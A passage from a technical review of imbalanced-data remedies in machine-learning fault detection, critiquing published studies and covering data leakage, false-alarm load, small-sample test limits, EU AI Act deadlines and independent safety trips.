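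The undersampling probably helped mainly by moving the threshold. Training on equal classes and raising an alarm at 0.5 has the same effect as using a threshold of 1/60 (0.017) on the original data, which is close to the 0.02 that these costs require. The support vector machine and AdaBoost kept their default decision rules, which suit errors of equal cost, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if those rules were adjusted too.

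ResNet-18 had a cost of only 22,728 when trained on just ten trucks, compared with 44,194 for the small image network. This is some evidence that pretraining on photographs helps when faults are scarce. But even the small network, trained on ten trucks, had a lower cost than AdaBoost trained on all 60,000, which again suggests that AdaBoost's threshold was the problem. Logistic regression had a cost of 231,030, worse than checking every truck or none. It missed about two-thirds of the failures and flagged about two-thirds of the other trucks, so something probably went wrong in the set-up.

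None of these results is a record. According to Scania's description of the data, the three best entries in the original 2016 challenge had costs of 9,920, 10,900 and 11,480. The winning entry missed 9 failures and raised 542 false alarms, while RUSBoost missed 18 and raised 533. Both made 551 errors, but RUSBoost's cost was 44% higher.

### Battery faults in electric cars

Li, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots*, tried to recognise four faults: uneven cells, abnormal self-discharge, loss of capacity and internal short circuits. Their data are 47,968 snapshots from 99 cars in service. In the main experiments, each snapshot covers 500 seconds of cell voltage around the end of charging, in 50 readings. The labels come from engineers who investigated recalled cars and took some of the batteries apart. The researchers split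 the data by car, so no car's snapshots appear in both the training and test sets.

They used two remedies at once. The first draws training snapshots at random, each with a weight of

β/n_c + (1 − β)/N,

where n_c is the number of snapshots in class c, N is the total and β is 0.5. This looks like a compromise halfway between the original mixture and full balance. But the terms 1/n_c add up to 1 within every class, so a class's share of the draws is proportional to 1 plus its original share. A class with 90% of the data is then drawn only 1.9 times as often as a class with 2%, which is close to balanced.

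The second remedy weights the loss by inverse class frequency, which would give the 2% class 45 times the weight of the 90% class. If these weights come from the original counts, as the published formula suggests, the two remedies together overcorrect by a factor of about 24.

The results fit that explanation. The average detection rate was above 95%, but the average F1 was only 0.84, which implies a precision of roughly 0.75. When the task was only to separate faulty cells from sound ones, F1 was between 0.69 and 0.80, depending on snapshot length.

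The accuracy of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues calculate accuracy for each of the five classes separately, counting true negatives, and then take the average. A snapshot with the wrong label counts as an error for two classes and as correct for the other three, so an average of 0.96 means that about 90% of snapshots had the right label. If 80% of the snapshots were free of faults, a classifier that labelled every snapshot "no fault" would score 0.92 by this method.

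The new network's average F1 was 6.33% higher than the best rival's. However, all the comparisons test the network's design, and none leaves out the balancing, so it is impossible to tell how much either remedy contributed or whether one alone would have worked better.

### A rocket valve with mostly faulty data

In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated rocket-engine valve driven by an electric motor. They started with ten types of failure but dropped seven that overlapped too much with normal running or with each other. The normal state and the three remaining faults each make up a quarter of the training data. For detection, 75% of the windows are therefore faulty, and a program that always predicts a fault is 75% accurate.

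Each window covers 0.1 seconds of 14 signals. The features are the average reconstruction errors, one per signal, of an autoencoder trained on normal data. A boosted-tree classifier then estimates the probability of a fault from these 14 features. The researchers split the simulated runs into training and test sets before cutting them into windows.

The study compared five remedies with no remedy, using one training run for each. The published precision and accuracy are only possible if half the test windows are faulty, or are weighted as if they were, so the reported accuracy is actually balanced accuracy. The false alarm rates below are derived from the same figures.

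| Remedy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | ROC area | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 67% | 61.6% | 84.2% | 0.041 |
| Class weights | 67.9% | 3.7% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 0.138 |
| Random oversampling | 67.8% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 0.138 |
| Random undersampling | 67.8% | 4.1% | 81.8% | 84.2% | 0.137 |
| SMOTE | 67.9% | 3.7% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 0.137 |
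| Threshold of 0.75 | 67.2% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 0.041 |

All five remedies produced nearly the same detector. They raised balanced accuracy by about 20 percentage points without changing the ranking of the windows, as expected from the log-odds formula when a remedy changes only the fault-rate term. Moving the threshold to the fault rate of the training data was the only remedy that left the predicted probabilities unchanged. The other four made the fault probabilities too low, because faults were the majority class and balancing reduced their share.

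Because 75% of the data are faulty, ordinary accuracy would not have shown the effect of the remedies. It would be 76% with no remedy and about 75% with any of the five, the same as for always predicting a fault. Yet the original detector raised an alarm on two-thirds of the normal windows. Correcting this lowered the detection rate by 23 points, which Basora and colleagues accepted because they considered false alarms the more serious error.

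After recalibration, the untreated model and the three resampled ones have reported calibration errors that are identical to four decimal places. Separately trained models are very unlikely to have such similar errors, so these figures may contain a mistake.

The final system adds up evidence over successive windows before it raises an alarm. On the development test set, it gave false alarms on 3% of normal runs and missed 31% of faulty ones. On a second test set, where only about 15% of windows were faulty, the false-alarm rate was 6% and the miss rate was 34%. The published precision for this second set is 91%, which again assumes equal classes. With 15% of windows faulty, the same error rates give a precision of 66%.

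The calibration error on the second set was 0.44, ten times as high as before. When the researchers removed the long normal runs that had changed the class proportions, the error disappeared. This demonstrates prior shift, because neither the model nor the remaining runs had changed.

Basora and colleagues suggest raising the threshold to 0.83 when the fault rate falls from 0.75 in training to 0.15 in use. They put these rates into the formula r/(r + r′), but the formula requires odds, which are 3 and 0.18. With odds, the threshold is 0.94 if false alarms and missed faults are equally serious. One of their own experiments supports a value near 0.94. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.92 reduced the number of false alarms from 21 to 1, while the share of faults missed rose from about 30% to 40%.

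Ahang's group reports detection rates of 88% to 99% for the Tennessee Eastman process, but most samples there are also faulty, so these rates could hide the same problem. Without a remedy, the valve detector scored 90.5%, which is within that range, even though it flagged two-thirds of the normal windows.

### A simulated wastewater plant

In *Diagnosing Faults in Wastewater Systems*, Zadkarami, Gernaey and colleagues (2025) simulated 609 days of a treatment plant, with 31 measurements every minute. Of the 876,960 samples, 87.8% are normal, so a classifier that always predicted "normal" would be right that often. About 6% have a sensor fault and another 6% have a process fault called sludge bulking. Only 330 samples, or five and a half hours, have both faults, so normal samples outnumber them 2,334 to 1.

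Their remedy sorts the normal samples into clusters and removes some from each cluster before training a recurrent network, a type designed for time series. They recommend removing 40%, which is a very mild correction. It multiplies the odds of a fault by 1/0.6, or 1.67, which has the same effect as lowering a two-class threshold from 0.5 to 0.375. The normal samples still outnumber all the fault samples combined by 1,400 to 1.

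The clustering doesn't seem to have mattered much either. Results were similar with two to six clusters. Removing the same share from every cluster, which is close to random undersampling, worked better than removing the smallest clusters entirely.

Weight decay had a much larger effect. In runs without undersampling, accuracy on the combined fault fell to zero or nearly zero when weight decay was above 0.0001. Fang's group predicted something similar when they showed that stronger weight decay makes rare classes merge at lower imbalance ratios. An engineer whose network never predicts a rare fault should check the weight decay before changing the data.

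With the best settings, the network classified at least 90% of the samples in each class correctly. Up to 10% of normal samples could therefore still trigger false alarms, which at one sample a minute would mean as many as 144 a day.

### Bearings, gears and motors on test rigs

Researchers can choose the imbalance ratio on a test rig. They usually keep the normal examples and discard faulty ones, so a higher ratio also means fewer faulty examples to learn from.

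*Balanced Adaptive Logit-Compensated Cross-Entropy and Quadratic Convolutional Network for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this design on three rigs, for bearings, gears and a motor. Every training set has 750 normal vibration segments. Each fault type has 150 segments at a normal-to-fault ratio of 5 and 25 at a ratio of 30. The test sets have 250 segments of each class, so a classifier that always predicts "normal" would have an accuracy of between 11% and 17%.

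The table shows the accuracy of their convolutional network with ordinary cross-entropy and then with their modified loss.

| Rig | Always "normal" | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 17% | 100% → 97% | 89% → 95% | 75% → 87% | 59% → 78% |
| Gears | 11% | 91% → 96% | 81% → 90% | 68% → 81% | 57% → 75% |
| Motor | 13% | 100% → 100% | 97% → 100% | 83% → 98% | 64% → 92% |

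The gains of 18 to 28 points at a ratio of 30 are large, and the comparison is cleaner than most because it uses the same network throughout. At a ratio of 5, the new loss made no difference on the motor and did slightly worse than ordinary training on the bearings.

Why the new loss works is less clear. It combines inverse-square-root class weights, label smoothing (which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others) and a form of logit adjustment. As printed, the adjustment has the opposite sign from the one Menon's group derived. For a fault with 3% of the training data, the printed formula adds 3.5 to the network's output during training, whereas Menon's subtracts 3.5. With the printed sign, the network can fit rare examples with lower outputs before the adjustment. If the program drops the adjustment after training, the network would favour the majority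 class even more. If the program keeps it, the network would behave like an ordinary one. Either the sign is a misprint or the gain comes from the other two parts.

A simpler method, adjusting the plain network's outputs after training, might also have achieved much of the gain. Every class is equally common in the test sets, so a network scores better as soon as it stops favouring "normal", and this adjustment would have that effect. In image tests by Menon's group, it achieved most of the gain from the adjusted loss. Zhang and colleagues did not try it. Their test sets also give little weight to false alarms, since a network that misclassified every healthy segment would lose only 11 to 17 points.

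Part of the accuracy may come from leakage. The bearing study uses 1,250 healthy segments of 2,048 readings each, but a one-minute recording has only 768,000 readings per sensor, so the randomly cut segments must overlap even if they come from both sensors.

Jiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Exploitation of Time- and Frequency-Domain Information for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, generated artificial fault data with a generative adversarial network. Its generator is trained against two discriminators. One tests whether the vibration signal looks real, and the other tests the signal's wavelet transform, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. At an imbalance ratio of 40, the network was trained on 10 real examples per fault class and generated 390 more. The test set has 100 real examples per class, so a classifier that always predicted the same class would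 score at most 25%.

A diagnostic network trained on data completed by the new adversarial network reached an accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 51.3% for ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE, and at least 70.5% for the other adversarial networks. At an imbalance ratio of 20, the new method reached 85.3%. Accuracy rose another two or three percentage points when the researchers switched to a stronger image network and averaged the predictions of two diagnostic networks, one for the raw signal and one for the wavelet transform.

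The comparison with ADASYN overstates the value of the generator, because the diagnostic networks differed. At a ratio of 20, the average detection rate was 61.8% with ADASYN and a network for raw signals. With artificial faults from the new generator, the same type of network reached 79.2%, and a network for wavelet images reached 85.0%. About a quarter of the 23-point difference therefore came from changing the classifier. Jiao and colleagues compare their method only with other ways of creating data. They give no results for the unbalanced data, class weights or adjusted outputs, so we can't tell from the 79.6% whether creating faults was necessary.

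In one quality check, they paired real signals at random with artificial signals from the same condition and found an average correlation of 0.93. This is puzzling because the peaks of two real vibration signals that start at arbitrary moments don't line up, so their correlation would normally be near zero. If the figure refers to the raw signals, the generator may be reproducing a nearly fixed waveform instead of the variety of real faults.

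In *An Imbalanced Fault Diagnosis Method Based on Multi-Sensor Selection and Graph Attention* (2026), Xiong, Shu and colleagues acknowledge that they neither used an explicit remedy for imbalance nor compared their method with one, which makes the study a useful reference point. Their network links each example to similar ones and learns from the whole group. The data come from a gearbox rig with eight sensors and cover a normal state and four bearing faults.

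They give the test set's class counts only for a ratio of 10, where it has 150 normal windows and 15 of each fault. The table's last column shows the score a classifier would get by always predicting "normal", assuming the other test sets also match their training ratios.

| Imbalance ratio | Accuracy | Always "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 71.4% |
| 30 | 94.4% | 88.2% |
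| 50 | 89.1% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| 100 | 82.1% | 96.2% |

At ratios of 50 and above, the network would then be less accurate than a program that always predicts the majority class. If the test sets were more balanced than that, 82.1% accuracy at a ratio of 100 could be a good result. The accuracies alone don't show which is the case.

At an imbalance ratio of 10, the rig data are easy enough for ordinary networks to classify accurately without a remedy. A standard convolutional network scored 97.3% and MobileNet-V2, a compact image network, scored 98.6%, against 98.9% for the new method in the same comparison. With 210 test windows, the 0.3-point lead over MobileNet-V2 is less than one window. Sensor selection, the other part of the method, lowered accuracy from 98.0% with all eight sensors to 93.6% with the selected four.

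### Comparing the results

The table compares the seven studies. The fault rates are for all fault types combined, in the training data before any remedy was applied.

| Data | Fault rate | Remedy | Main comparison | Tuned threshold tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scania trucks | 1.7% | Undersampling | Cost of 57,800 for AdaBoost, 14,330 for RUSBoost | No |
| Car batteries | Not given | Weighted sampling and class weights | No run without the remedies | No |
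| Rocket valve | 75% | Five, compared separately | Balanced accuracy of 61.6% without a remedy, about 82% with any | Yes |
| Wastewater plant | 12% | Mild undersampling | At least 90% correct in each class | No |
| Three test rigs | 14–62% | Modified loss | Gains of 18 to 28 points at a ratio of 30 | No |
| Bearing rig, artificial faults | 7–38% | Adversarial network | 79.6%, against 51.3% with ADASYN | No |
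| Gearbox rig | 4–44% | None | Accuracy of 98.9% at a ratio of 5, 82.1% at 100 | Not applicable |

The clearest gains over a plain baseline are on the trucks, the valve and the three rigs. In each case, the researchers used a measure that rewards a shift towards the minority class: a cost ratio of 50 for the trucks, balanced accuracy for the valve and accuracy on equal classes for the rigs. Shifting the decision threshold could produce such gains without improving how the detector ranks samples. Only the valve study reports the ROC area with and without the remedies, and the area hardly changed.

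The remedies may still improve a network's ability to recognise faults in some cases. With 25 examples per fault, the modified loss may have helped the rig networks to learn better features. The researchers could easily check for this without retraining. They would need only the plain network's outputs on held-out data, a threshold or set of class corrections chosen from those outputs, and the same test score as before.

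The valve study is also the only one of the seven that treats a faulty majority as the problem to solve, although faults outnumber normal segments in some of the training sets from the three rigs too. At a ratio of 5, the gear data have 750 normal segments and 1,200 faulty ones (62% faulty). Zhang and colleagues define the ratio separately for each fault type and describe these data as having too few faults. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but a two-class detector trained on the same segments would tend to raise false alarms.

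## Will a good test score hold up in a working plant?

A good test score often won't hold up in a working plant. Many published scores come from test examples that closely resemble the training examples, and on new machines the same classifier may do little better than guessing. Even a score without this problem can mislead if faults are much more common in the test set than in the plant, because the number of alarms the crew has to check depends mostly on how many healthy readings the detector judges. And a test with only a few faults can't establish a high detection rate, even if the detector catches all of them.

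### Resampling before the split

Data leakage means information about the test examples reaches the model during training. With imbalanced data, a common cause is resampling the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets.

Suppose an engineer balances the pump data by random oversampling and then trains on a random 80% of the enlarged dataset. Each faulty window in the test set then has about 78 identical copies in the training set, so the network can classify it correctly by memorising the copies. SMOTE is only slightly less harmful. Of the 98 synthetic windows made from each faulty one, about 78 end up in the training set, and about eight of those lie less than a tenth of the way from the original window to its neighbour.

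*Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) measured the effect on models that predict diagnoses from features of medical images. One experiment used random data, on which no model can truly beat an ROC area of 0.5. Models scored about 0.5 when SMOTE was applied only to the training data, but up to 0.90 when it was applied before the data was split.

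On 15 real datasets, resampling before setting aside the test data raised the ROC area by as much as 0.34 and produced an apparent improvement in the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities, of up to 0.18. The error in the ROC area grew by roughly 0.10 for each unit added to the imbalance ratio. None of these datasets had a ratio above 4, so at the ratios of 50 or 100 found in fault data, this leakage could push a score close to its maximum.

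Demircioğlu gives a possible example of leakage from a study of thyroid cancer, in which 212 of 9,738 patients had tumours in the lungs. The researchers resampled the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and reported an ROC area of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Undersampling creates no new examples and raised the ROC area by at most 0.042 in Demircioğlu's own tests, so leakage may explain most of the difference.

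Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply SMOTE or similar methods to a practical problem, checked the full text of 110, and found the mistake in 46. After adjusting for the number of papers published in each period, they estimate the share at 37%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. Another 23 papers did not describe whether resampling came before or after the split. The sample covers many fields, with medicine the largest, so the share in fault detection could be different.

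If faults are the majority, oversampling copies normal examples instead, and leakage makes the false alarm rate look too low.

The remedy is to split the data first and fit every later step to the training data alone. These steps include scaling the features, choosing which ones to keep and creating altered copies of the signals, all of which Vieira and colleagues list as sources of leakage. They also warn against using the test set to choose between models.

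### Windows from the same recording

Leakage can occur without resampling. If an engineer cuts a recording into windows and splits them at random between the training and test sets, both sets contain data from the same bearing, on the same day and at the same speed. The network can learn to recognise the recording instead of the fault.

Several groups have re-split the Case Western bearing data to measure this. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) describe two of these attempts in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*. Hendriks's group first split the recordings by motor load, which puts the same damaged bearings in both the training and test sets, and its networks reached 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53% when the group split by fault size, so that the networks had not seen the test set's damaged bearings in training. Abburi's group found that a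 naive Bayes classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% with a random split to 69.5% when the training and test sets contained different faulty bearings.

These comparisons changed both the training data and the test data, so part of the drop could come from less varied training data. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by training a network once and changing only the test recordings. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the fault types, for networks trained on raw vibration signals.

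| Test recordings | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later part of the training recordings | 100% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Same bearings in another condition | 100% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Other bearings | 63.2% | 54.3% | 87.3% |

In the Case Western data, each network learned from only three recordings, one per fault type. It still scored 100% on the same three bearings at other loads, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised those bearings. The drop to 63.2% may slightly overstate the effect of switching to new bearings, because their faults were also a different size. In the Ottawa data, the middle row shows a smaller effect partly because only the severe faults in that test set came from familiar bearings.

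Leakage can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong design. On new Paderborn bearings, a network scored 77.0% with the envelope spectrum, which shows how regularly the vibration rises and falls, but only 54.3% with the raw signal. When the test windows came from the training recordings, the scores were 100% and 98.6%, so the two inputs would have seemed almost equally good. In a separate test on new Case Western bearings, a random forest with hand-made features scored 85.1% and the best neural network scored 74.5%.

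A simulation by the same group shows how this happens. Each simulated bearing had a few features that indicated a fault and one strong feature that only identified the bearing. No classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy using the fault features alone. Logistic regression exceeded that limit on bearings in the training set by learning to identify each one. A small decision tree was more accurate than logistic regression on new bearings once the training set had at least four bearings.

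Most published results on bearings have this weakness. According to Vieira and colleagues, earlier reviewers found it in 40 of 41 Case Western studies published between 2008 and 2020. In their own sample of 18 papers from 2025, eight split the data at random, nine split by operating condition and one gave no details. All 18 reported results above 94%. A few studies of the Paderborn data appear to separate the bearings properly and still report high scores, including 98.3% accuracy in the original paper. Vieira and colleagues couldn't reproduce those scores.

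The 2019 review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* reported that most deep networks scored above 95% on the Case Western data. It attributed the high scores to the use of drilled or engraved faults, which it said are easier to detect than natural wear. That may be part of the reason, but it would not explain why scores fall sharply on other bearings with faults made in the same way.

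When most of the data comes from faulty bearings, the healthy class is the hardest to split between training and test sets. Case Western recorded only one pair of healthy bearings, so any split of those recordings puts the same bearings in both sets. Hendriks's group had to accept this overlap. Vieira's group instead trains on the healthy bearing at one end of the motor and tests on the one at the other end, so a single bearing represents all healthy machines in each set.

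The training and test data should be split by whatever will be new when the detector is in use. If the same pumps will run with replacement bearings, the engineer should keep all the data from each bearing in one set. Plants often don't record which bearing was installed when, so Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor position, or by groups of neighbouring sensors, since one sensor can pick up vibration from several bearings. If the detector will monitor new pumps, the engineer should hold out whole pumps for testing. The test recordings should also be later than the training recordings, because a detector in use can't have been trained on future data.

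### The alarm load

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 machines and the detector judges each one every hour. That makes 24,000 judgements a day. If nearly all the machines are healthy, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 240 false alarms a day. If each takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all would take 80 hours, or ten eight-hour shifts.

If each machine develops one fault a year on average, the company has 2.7 new faults a day. A detector that finds 90% of them gives about 2.5 useful warnings a day, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and healthy examples, the same detector would have a precision of 98.9%.

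Many published test sets have artificial class proportions. In 46 of the 110 applications that Intharah and colleagues checked, the researchers calculated their results on resampled test data. A reader can correct the precision if the paper gives the detection and false alarm rates, as an earlier section explained, but not if it gives only the accuracy.

It is more practical to start from the crew's capacity. If the crew can check ten false alarms a day, the false alarm rate must be at most 10/24,000, or 0.04%. The engineer can then set the threshold for that rate and see how many faults the detector still finds. The detectors in the bearing studies are far from such a level. On new Case Western bearings, the random forest needed false alarm rates of 27% to 42%, depending on the fault type, to find 90% of the faults. (These rates count bearings with a different fault as well as healthy ones.)

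Requiring several alarms in a row can greatly reduce false alarms, but only if the errors are independent. If each hourly judgement of 1,000 machines had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 240 false alarms a day, but three in a row on the same machine only about once every six weeks. But the same 240 daily alarms could come from ten unusual machines that exceed the threshold every hour, and requiring three in a row would then remove almost none of them. Grouping repeated alarms into one case per machine would help more, since the crew would have ten cases to check instead of 240.

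The false alarm rate doesn't show how many separate alarm episodes each machine has. An engineer can find out by running the detector on a few weeks of continuous recordings from healthy machines and counting the episodes on each one.

### Whether anyone responds

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond late, or not at all, after too many false alarms. It lowers the detection rate in practice. If a detector finds 90% of faults but the crew acts on only half of its alarms, the crew will catch about 45% of the faults in time.

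Aircraft maintenance companies are dealing with false alerts now. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* described them as adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Boeing tells customers of its aircraft monitoring service that it has changed the alert logic and frequency to reduce clutter.

In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, three Boeing engineers, Sindewald, Latini and Rice (2025), explain how a company can manage thousands of alerts. They warn that operators can grow tired of alerts and distrust them if old ones are never retired. Before releasing an alert, they test it on live data, partly to check whether its developers saw only what they expected in the historical records. The length of the settling-in period that follows depends on how often the fault and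 the alert are expected to occur.

Boeing's engineers then track how many alerts operators act on. They consider an alert poor if operators often reject it or let it expire, unless there is another explanation, such as missing spare parts. They calculate precision and detection rate only for the worst alerts, because doing so requires maintenance records that may be hard to get. This is a practical way to find nuisance alarms, but operators can reject a correct warning, and tracking their responses doesn't show when an alert failed to go off during a fault. Sindewald and colleagues don't yet report how much the approach improves results.

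Their example of a cooling-air valve on the Boeing 737 MAX also shows why a good test score can stop being relevant. Most failures came from a torn seal, and the engineers developed an alert for it. The supplier then changed the valve, which greatly reduced the failures and made the alert obsolete on modified aircraft. Operators now want warnings for the new valve, but its failures are less well understood.

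### What a few test faults can prove

A detector that finds all 20 faults in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If it misses a fraction m of faults, the probability that it misses none of 20 independent faults is (1 − m)²⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 13.9%.

For n faults and no misses, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. Solving for n gives the number of faults needed to establish a given detection rate. The table also shows how many are needed if the detector misses one or two.

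| Detection rate to establish | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 faults | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 faults | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 faults | 473 | 628 |

A company with 1,000 machines and one fault a year on each would record 299 faults in less than four months. A plant with 20 pumps that each fail once in five years would need about 75 years to record that many. Such a plant can't establish a 99% detection rate from its own records, and combining data from several plants helps only if the machines and faults are similar.

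These numbers refer to separate faults, not windows. Vieira and colleagues had up to 240 test segments in the Ottawa data, but the segments came from only 24 recordings, and many received nearly the same score. A proper split of the Case Western data leaves six faulty bearings in the test set. A classifier that found all six could still have a true miss rate of 39%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.04%, an engineer needs about 7,200 independent healthy readings with no false alarms. One pump produces that many hourly readings in ten months, but they are not independent, so the engineer needs readings from many pumps.

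The limit also applies only if nobody chose the detector for its result on the same faults. A detector with a true detection rate of 90% has a 12% chance of finding all 20 faults. If an engineer tests ten such detectors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect result is 73%. The chosen detector therefore needs a new test on faults that were not used to choose it.

The calculation also covers only the kinds of fault included in the test, so a detector that found 299 damaged bearings may still miss every leaking seal.

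### What the rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for systems it classes as high-risk to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the supplier must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions.

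None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Another firm, in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* places critical infrastructure in the first group. The second group includes AI used as a safety component. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists lifts among the products in the second group. One reason for the delay is that the necessary technical standards were not ready.

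Whether a fault detector is high-risk therefore depends on what it is used for. Software that only suggests when to replace a factory pump's bearing probably isn't high-risk. The same software could be if it served as a safety component in a public water supply, where a missed fault might endanger people.

The Act sets no minimum detection rate or number of faults. "Representative" data need not be balanced. An engineer may have good reasons to balance the training data, but a test set with equal classes would not represent a plant where faults are rare. Because accuracy alone is not very informative when faults are rare, useful instructions would also include the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the test conditions.

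ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. The report distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function and ordinary safety equipment that protects people from a machine controlled by AI. Relying on ordinary safety equipment is much easier to justify when there are few faults to test with, because the safety case doesn't depend on the classifier's detection rate.

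In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people. It asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the data cover them. The test data must also be independent of the training data. Researchers often split windows from the same recordings randomly into training and test sets, which would be hard to defend under this guidance.

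### Limiting reliance on the classifier

An independent trip is a device that stops a machine when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the pump, it might be a switch that cuts the power when the bearing gets too hot. It reacts later than a good classifier, often after some damage, but it is simple enough to test by heating the sensor.

Suppose the classifier misses 14% of dangerous faults and the trip misses 5%. If their failures are independent, they both miss only 0.7% of these faults. But if they share a sensor that is broken during 2% of dangerous faults, the combined miss rate can't be below 2%. The trip should therefore have its own sensor, wiring and power supply. The engineer should also check that the trip responds to the faults that matter, since a temperature switch won't detect a cracked casing.

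With a trip in place, the classifier's job is to give earlier warning. A cautious operator can use it to add inspections but not to cancel scheduled ones. A missed fault then leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the classifier, as long as the crew doesn't become less careful. Postponing maintenance when the classifier labels a machine healthy saves more money, but it requires much stronger evidence that the classifier rarely misses faults.

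A person can also review each alarm before anyone stops a machine. *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) recommends keeping human oversight of critical maintenance decisions. Review can reduce unnecessary shutdowns, but only if there are few enough alarms for the reviewer to examine each one properly.

Reviewing alarms does not reveal faults that never cause one. To find these, the crew has to inspect a random sample of the machines that the classifier labels healthy. If one such machine in 1,000 has a hidden fault, ten inspections a day will find one about every 100 days. That is too slow to measure the miss rate precisely, so the crew should also check the recordings after every breakdown to see whether the classifier had raised an alarm.
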